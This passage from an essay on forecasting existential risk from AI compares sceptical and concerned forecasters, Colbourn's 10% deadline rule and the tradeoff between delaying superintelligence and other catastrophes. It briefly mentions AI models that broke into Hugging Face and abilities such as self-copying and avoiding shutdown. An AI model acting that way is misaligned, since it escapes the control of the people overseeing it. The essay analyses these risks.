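The groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned participants gave a median 40% chance of a severely bad outcome from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. The concerned group expected most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years.

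Some of this agreement arises because the thousand-year question counted more outcomes. The forecasts for 2100 covered only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The thousand-year question also counted a 50% fall in population or a severe drop in human well-being. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall by 2100, nearly 20 times the 0.12% they gave for an existential catastrophe by then. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the broader list of outcomes explains a good deal of the agreement, along with the longer period.

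Even so, the groups disagree less than their forecasts of 20% and 0.12% suggest. Some sceptics thought their own numbers worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". All the forecasts date from 2023, before the models that broke into Hugging Face existed. The sceptics had said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds more than theoretical arguments would.

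The most useful question for both sides was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer should narrow the disagreement between a typical pair of participants only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong reached a similar conclusion from very different evidence. In *Why They Disagree* (2026), they used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, who aren't a representative sample. Guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mostly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, not in their values or their view of current facts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will become capable and whether people could recover from a failure.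 Whether there will be time to correct mistakes depends largely on the gap.

### The year when the risk reaches 10%

In *AI Risk timelines*, Colbourn (2026) argues that forecasters should lead with the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, instead of the usual median, and that governments should treat that year as the deadline for a treaty banning superintelligence. He thinks it would be absurd, with everyone's life at stake, to wait until disaster is as likely as not. If astronomers spotted what might be an alien spacecraft, he argues, people wouldn't wait for the chance of a landing to reach 50% before they prepared.

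This is a good argument for paying attention to early dates. But the 10% in Colbourn's headline is the chance he gave of AGI arriving in 2026, and he uses that date as a deadline for preventing catastrophe. A commenter pointed out that the Metaculus forecasts behind that figure define AGI by a handful of tests, including school mathematics and an old video game, and that a system could pass them without being dangerous. Colbourn replied that such an AI could do AI research and would quickly improve itself into a superintelligence. He thought that even if this took a couple of years, people would probably cross the point of no return soon after AGI.

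His deadline therefore depends on a short gap and a high chance of catastrophe. Another commenter rejected the second assumption too, putting the chance of doom after AGI at no more than 10%.

In the worked example, the risk of crossing the point of no return with a hostile AI reaches 10% in 2031 if there is no gap. It reaches 10% in 2056 with four gap lengths and a fixed 20% chance of catastrophe, or in mid-2040 if shorter gaps are more dangerous. Applying Colbourn's rule to catastrophe would require one of these dates rather than the date of AGI.

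Even then, 10% is an arbitrary level. One of the sceptics considered 1% high, and at that level the deadline in the example would be mid-2028 with either set of chances. A government would also have to start before its deadline, because a treaty takes years to negotiate and put into effect.

### Other dangers during a long gap

Estimates of AI risk leave out other catastrophes that could happen while people wait for superintelligence. McAleese uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between step risks and state risks. A step risk comes with a particular event, such as the arrival of superintelligence. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, builds up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable to it. A superintelligence that shared human goals could protect people from many state risks, so delaying it would leave people exposed to those risks for longer.

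McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers the chance by about one percentage point. State risks, which accumulate over time, add up to about 0.003% a year based on estimates in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. That is 300 times less than the reduction from a year of research. If there were no other dangers, people could wait a thousand years for superintelligence without much extra risk.

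However, other new technologies also bring step risks. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic this century at 1 in 30, and gives similar figures for other dangers people might create. Together these risks total about 8%, not far below his 10% for AI. McAleese concludes that delaying AI by a year would probably still be worthwhile, but delaying it by centuries probably wouldn't, especially if alignment research has diminishing returns.

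Alexander is more pessimistic than Ord. He gives a 15% chance of other disasters during a 30-year pause, or 0.5% a year, whereas Ord's figures come to about 0.08% a year. The next table adds each rate to the worked example's falling chances of catastrophe.

| Gap | Risk from AI | Total risk if other dangers add 0.5% a year | Total risk if they add 0.08% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 40% | 40% | 40% |
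| 6 years | 25% | 27% | 25% |
| 25 years | 10% | 21% | 12% |
| 60 years | 5% | 34% | 10% |

At Alexander's rate, the 25-year gap is the safest, and a 60-year gap is more dangerous than a six-year gap. At Ord's rate, the longest gap is slightly safer than the 25-year gap. Very short gaps are the most dangerous at either rate, so the case for extending the gap to a few decades is much stronger than the case for extending it further.

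Both rates might change during the gap, because AGI would already exist and could help people develop vaccines and detect attacks, or help someone design a pathogen. Alexander's guess covers only 30 years, but the table extends it to 60.

McAleese would rather change the order in which technologies arrive. If governments slowed research on dangerous technologies such as synthetic biology and sped up work on protection against them, people could delay superintelligence without facing the other dangers alone. McAleese admits that this much coordination may be hard to achieve.
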